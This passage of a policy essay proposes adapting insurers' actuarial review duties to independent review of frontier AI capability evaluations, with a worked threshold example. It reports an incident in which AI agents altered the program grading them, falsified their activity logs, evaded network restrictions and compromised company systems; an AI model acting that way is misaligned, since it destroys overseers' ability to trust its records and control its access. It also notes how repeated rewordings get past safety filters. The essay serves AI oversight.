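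The duty to check methods and assumptions transfers most easily to AI developers. Article 272 in EIOPA's rulebook requires an actuarial method to suit the line of business and the way the insurer manages it. Similarly, a test that gives a model one attempt does not suit a product whose users can try a hundred times. The rule on homogeneous risk groups is also useful, because an average score doesn't show which tasks a model can do. Two models can both score 50% on a test of 20 easy and 20 hard tasks, one by completing all the easy tasks and the other by completing half of each kind. The second model is more dangerous if an attacker needs the skills in the hard tasks.

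Insurers must also justify material differences between one year's calculation and the next. A developer could do the same for each new model's test results. If the new model scores 20 points higher than the old one, but the developer has also improved the test software, the reviewer can run the old model on the new software to see how much of the rise comes from the software.

AI developers would do better not to copy the actuarial function's duty to coordinate the calculation of technical provisions, because it makes the function judge work that it helped to produce. Technical reviewers should be able to rerun a test, but should not design or run the original. Because they would know the tests less well than the evaluation team, they would need full access to the team's records and the right to question its staff.

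The rules on data also fit well. Complete data would include every transcript, accurate data would have correct grades, and appropriate data would exclude problems the model had seen in training. But an AI model, unlike an insurance claim, may be able to alter the records used to assess it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents under evaluation changed the program that graded them and falsified logs of their own activity. A technical reviewer would therefore need records that the model cannot access, a precaution the actuarial rules do not need.

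Uncertainty is easiest to state for a single test score, where ordinary statistics apply. But no set of test results yields a probability that a model has harmful aims its developer has missed. A sensitivity analysis can still show the board which assumption the conclusion depends on most, for example that the model is not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

The duty to compare estimates with experience is harder to transfer to AI developers. A car insurer has thousands of claims a year and learns within a few years what they cost. A developer can build up a similar record for some questions. For example, it could record a prediction before release that no outside tester will get the model past 50% on a set of hacking tasks within six months, and check it later. No such record exists for catastrophes. If every release carried a 25% chance of one, a developer would have a 6% chance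 of getting through ten releases without one (0.75¹⁰), so even ten safe releases are weak evidence that the risk is small.

Near misses are the best substitute. In the OpenAI incident of May to July 2026, agents got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A duty to investigate deviations, like the one in EIOPA's Guideline 49, would have made someone responsible for explaining the traffic in May, although they might still have explained it wrongly.

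### Opinions on release policy and safeguards

An AI developer's release policy, like an insurer's underwriting policy, determines which risks the company accepts, but the developer accepts them on behalf of everyone else. A reviewer giving an opinion on the release policy would assess whether its thresholds match the dangers, and what the company does when a test cannot show whether a model is above or below a threshold.

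AI developers can face anti-selection, as insurers do. If rival developers tighten their safeguards, people who want help with a cyberattack will move to a developer that has not, and its users will become more dangerous even though its own rules have stayed the same. A developer may also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run and modify it. Like an option or guarantee in an insurance policy, this may do little harm in most cases and a great deal in a bad one.

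The central conclusion of an actuary's underwriting opinion is whether premiums cover the expected claims from the same policies. A reviewer at an AI developer has no basis for a similar conclusion that the price of a model covers its risk, because customers pay to use the model, and that revenue may be unrelated to the harm the model could do to other people.

Safeguards, like reinsurance, limit the damage from a risk the company has already accepted, although reinsurance pays after a loss and safeguards are supposed to prevent one. Article 272 requires an analysis of reinsurance under stress, and safeguards need the same. For example, if a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, an attacker who tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

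Adding another filter may help less than it seems to. Two filters that each miss one dangerous request in 100 will together miss only one in 10,000 if they fail independently, but one in 100 if the same trick gets past both. An insurance group has a similar problem when one of its companies buys reinsurance from another. The opinion should therefore cover how much protection the developer is counting on and whether anyone has tested the safeguards together.

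### A model close to its threshold

A hypothetical AI developer tests whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks. Its policy requires stronger safeguards before release if the model completes at least 50% of the test tasks. The model completes 12 of 40 tasks, or 30%, and the evaluation team concludes that it is below the threshold.

The technical reviewers read the transcripts of the 28 failures. In six, a fault in the grading program would have made it reject any answer, and the records do not show whether the model succeeded. The reviewers exclude these six tasks, which raises the score to 12 of 34. They also notice that the model was often still working when its time ran out. When they rerun the 34 sound tasks with four times the time limit, it completes 18.

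The table includes a 95% interval, a range of plausible values for the model's true success rate. It is approximately p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. For the last row, this gives 0.53 ± 0.17.

| Test | Tasks completed | Score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original result | 12 of 40 | 30% | 16% to 44% |
| Without the faulty tasks | 12 of 34 | 35% | 19% to 51% |
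| With more time | 18 of 34 | 53% | 36% to 70% |

The evaluation team's conclusion was already in doubt before the model got more time. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the score by only five points, but it moved the top of the interval past 50%.

If the model could complete all six missing tasks with more time, its score would be 24 of 40, or 60%, compared with 18 of 40, or 45%, if it could complete none. The reviewers also need to check the successes, because a program that wrongly rejects answers may also wrongly accept some. If two of the 18 were false, the score on the sound tasks would fall to 47%.

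Their finding for the board might read:

> The evaluation does not support the conclusion that the model is below the 50% threshold. This review excludes six of the 40 tasks because a grading fault rejected every answer. On the other 34, the model completed 12 within the original time limit and 18 (53%) with four times as long. The time limit made the largest difference, and this review relies on the longer run because a real attacker would not face that limit. With so few tasks, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%, which includes both sides of the threshold. The model was still making progress on five tasks when the longer run ended, so 53% may be too low. A check of all 18 successes found no errors. The company should apply the stronger safeguards before release, unless a larger test with repaired tasks shows that the model is below the threshold.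 The evaluation team accepts the finding on grading but disagrees about the time limit, which it considers realistic for an attacker with a small budget.

The finding is not that the model is dangerous, because the evidence cannot show that either. It also includes what the evaluation team disputes, so the directors can ask both sides about attackers' budgets. An evaluator with less time might have missed the problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, 2026) argues that outside evaluators often get too little time, information and access to the model, and that expanding access can reduce the number of dangerous abilities that tests miss (false negatives).

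A larger test would narrow the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many tasks. Near a score of 50%, an interval of ten points either way requires about 96 tasks, and one of five points either way requires about 384. The formula also treats the tasks as a random sample of the attacks people might attempt. Developers usually pick tasks by hand, so the interval understates the true uncertainty.

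Without a review duty, directors might never hear about a score that is wrongly low. Under Amazon's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), evaluators report any result above a critical threshold to senior leaders. If the threshold were 50%, a score of 30% would not trigger a report, even if it was wrongly low. Amazon also reviews evaluation results before a launch, but the assessment found no clear mention of anyone whose job is to advise and challenge management, and gave the framework 10% on that point.

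### Missing records, standards and people

AI developers have nothing comparable to the decades of claims that actuaries can learn from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that the most advanced AI changes too fast and is too general-purpose for conventional actuarial approaches. AI Frontiers replies that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a loss history, and set cautious prices where the evidence was thin. These examples show that insurers will accept risks without a loss history, but not that they estimated those risks well.

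A better reply is that much of a technical reviewer's work doesn't need a record of losses. In the example, the reviewers found the grading fault and the short time limit by reading transcripts and rerunning tasks. The objection does hold for the probability of a catastrophe, because nobody knows enough to give the board a precise figure.

No profession can discipline a careless AI evaluator. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on the protocols or scope of outside assessments, or on how companies should act on the results, so a disciplinary body would have few agreed standards to enforce. But Solvency II does not require members of the actuarial function to belong to a professional association, and the Federal Reserve's concept of effective challenge depends on objective, informed reviewers. A regulator could approve the head reviewer, as Ireland's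 does for the head of the actuarial function, and demand an explanation if the company dismisses them. Written standards could start with a few minimum checks, such as regrading a sample of successes and failures, and expand as reviewers discover new faults.

The regulators are inexperienced too. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts AI with banking and nuclear power, which have widely accepted measures of risk. A nuclear regulator can ask how often a plant's design is likely to lead to core damage, but experts don't agree on how to measure the safety of an AI model. The essay argues that this is a reason to give supervisors broad discretion rather than rely on fixed rules. It concedes that discretion makes regulatory capture worse, because supervisors may hope for jobs at the companies or come to share their outlook.

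Technical review reports would give an inexperienced regulator a list of weaknesses that it might not find by itself. The regulator would still have to judge which ones were serious and then act. Even an experienced regulator may not act. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that Switzerland's financial supervisor had broad powers and had expressed concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years before it collapsed in 2023.

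The shortage of qualified people is a more immediate problem. According to the LessWrong essay, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest US bank groups in 2014, and only three to six US companies are developing the most advanced AI. At the same staffing level, the regulator would need 45 to 120 people. Ten internal reviewers at each developer would add another 30 to 60.

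Not all of the reviewers need to be experts on AI safety. A good software engineer can find a broken grading program, a statistician can calculate the interval, and a security tester can judge whether the time limit is realistic. The hardest posts to fill are the few that require combining these findings into a conclusion. Developers already employ many of the people who could do this, so the duty would take some of them away from running evaluations and could make the original tests worse.

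### Frequent releases and irreversible harm

An annual report suits an insurer whose claims take years to settle, but major AI models are released only about 110 days apart, so an annual report would often come too late. The report should therefore be split in two. A short one before each release would cover that model's evaluations, and an annual one would cover slower questions, such as whether past conclusions were right and whether the release policy still makes sense. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division for outside audits, with periodic governance reviews and extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident.

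The first report may need to come before a model's public release. The LessWrong essay argues that the most serious future risks are likely to arise during development, when a company uses its newest model for its own AI research. A reviewer who sees the evaluations only at release would miss that period.

Even a good timetable may not leave enough time to do the work. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each new generation took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Developers would also publish a rule, set in advance, on which checks must be complete before the next step. Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe "review debt", the unresolved findings that a company carries from one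 model to the next. A technical reviewer could list these in every report. In the example, if the company released the model without repairing the six tasks and tested its successor on the same ones, the board would see from the list that a known fault had affected two models.

The possibility of irreversible harm weakens the analogy most. An insurer that finds its reserves too low can usually raise them the following year. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in current regulation.

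This objection is an argument for reviewing earlier and asking for more evidence, since a reviewer who finds the fault after an irreversible release can only explain what went wrong. It also means reviewers should treat the two kinds of release differently. In the example, the company might reasonably offer the model to a few known customers while it repaired the test, but it could not limit access in this way if it published the weights.

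### Findings without a capital figure

When an insurer's board accepts that its reserves are too low, the insurer's own funds automatically fall and may drop below the capital requirement. At an AI developer, however, the directors could fully accept the technical reviewers' finding and change nothing.

If liability insurance were compulsory, the premium could be the figure that a critical finding raises. AI Frontiers expects insurers to charge more when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate. But this would work only for harms small enough for insurers to cover, and only if the insurer saw the finding.

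A release policy could also create the consequence directly by requiring the stronger safeguards unless the whole 95% interval was below 50%. The model in the example would have needed them even after completing 12 of 34 tasks, because the top of that interval was 51%. The company could no longer benefit from an imprecise test. If it had used 100 sound tasks and the model had completed 35, the interval would have ended at about 44%, and the company could have released the model with ordinary safeguards.

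The rule would cause false alarms. A model whose true success rate is 35% would trigger the stronger safeguards more than half the time if tested on 34 tasks, and about one time in eight if tested on 100. The developer would therefore have a financial reason to pay for better tests, much as an insurer with better data can justify a lower estimate. The developer would also have a reason to choose tasks that the model is likely to fail, so the reviewers would have to check the tasks as carefully as the score.

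### Three designs for the duty

A technical review function could send its findings only to the board, also send them to a regulator, or have the power to delay a release. The table shows what would happen under each design after the finding that the model may have reached its threshold.

| Design | What happens to the finding | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | The directors read it and decide | Reviewers can be frank, and the company needs no new regulator | The directors may ignore it |
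| Report copied to a regulator | The regulator receives it at the same time as the board | Managers and directors cannot keep it to themselves | The regulator may act too late |
| Power to delay release | The reviewers hold back the model for a limited time | The finding has an effect even if nobody else acts | Reviewers may be too cautious, or too afraid to use the power |

Reporting only to the board would follow the EU's rules for the actuarial function most closely. British insurers' persistent optimism about their reserves suggests that such reports are not enough by themselves, but they could still help a board that wants good advice. The internal teams promised under the White House accord could start producing them in January.

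Outside evaluators do not fully solve the problem of boards ignoring their reviewers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that developers control the terms of outside evaluations, whether they invite the evaluators or pay them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with employee-like access, but there are already disputes over what the evaluators may publish.

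Copying the report to a regulator would stop the directors from keeping a warning secret, and would take little extra work once the report exists. ARI, a US group that campaigns on AI policy, describes a system in which each developer names a chief safety officer as the regulator's main contact. The regulator should receive the full report, because Irish insurers' short signed opinions often omitted weaknesses that the longer reports discussed. Reviewers might write less frankly for a regulator than for their own directors. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest leaving the names of staff who object out of the public record, which would protect junior employees but not the head reviewer who signs the report.

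Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and propose a supervisor with the power to stop certain actions, including the release of a model above a stated level of capability. All the developers would pay into a fund for the supervisor, so that none of them could threaten to cut off its money. They cite NASA, where a separate team with its own budget and managers checks software that astronauts' lives depend on. The paper is more useful as a description of how such a power might work than as evidence that it would, because it relies mostly on analogies with other fields and three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions.

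An internal office could not be as independent as this supervisor, because the developer would employ the reviewers and set their budget. Giving them an unlimited veto would also replace the board's judgement with theirs. If the public blamed them for every harmful release but never for a needless delay, they would have good reason to object too often. But managers would put them under heavy pressure not to object.

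A short delay would avoid some of these problems. For example, the reviewers could hold back a release for ten business days if the interval around a score included the threshold, or if they could not finish a check the policy required. Only the regulator could extend the delay, a limit that Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose for emergency stops. Ten business days are about an eighth of the 110 days between releases. In the example, this might be long enough to repair the six tasks and run them again, but probably not to write 60 new ones, so the regulator would soon have to decide whether to extend the delay.

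A developer that adopted the delay on its own could fall behind its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues would make such stops binding only after a set number of developers had signed up. A law would bind every developer in its jurisdiction at once, though foreign rivals might still gain an advantage.

The best minimum requirement is probably to copy the report to a regulator, since this addresses a known weakness of the actuarial function without giving employees the final decision. The case for also requiring a delay before release is strongest when the release cannot be undone. A regulator who reads the finding a week late can still have a model withdrawn if it runs on the developer's own computers, but not if the developer has published the weights.
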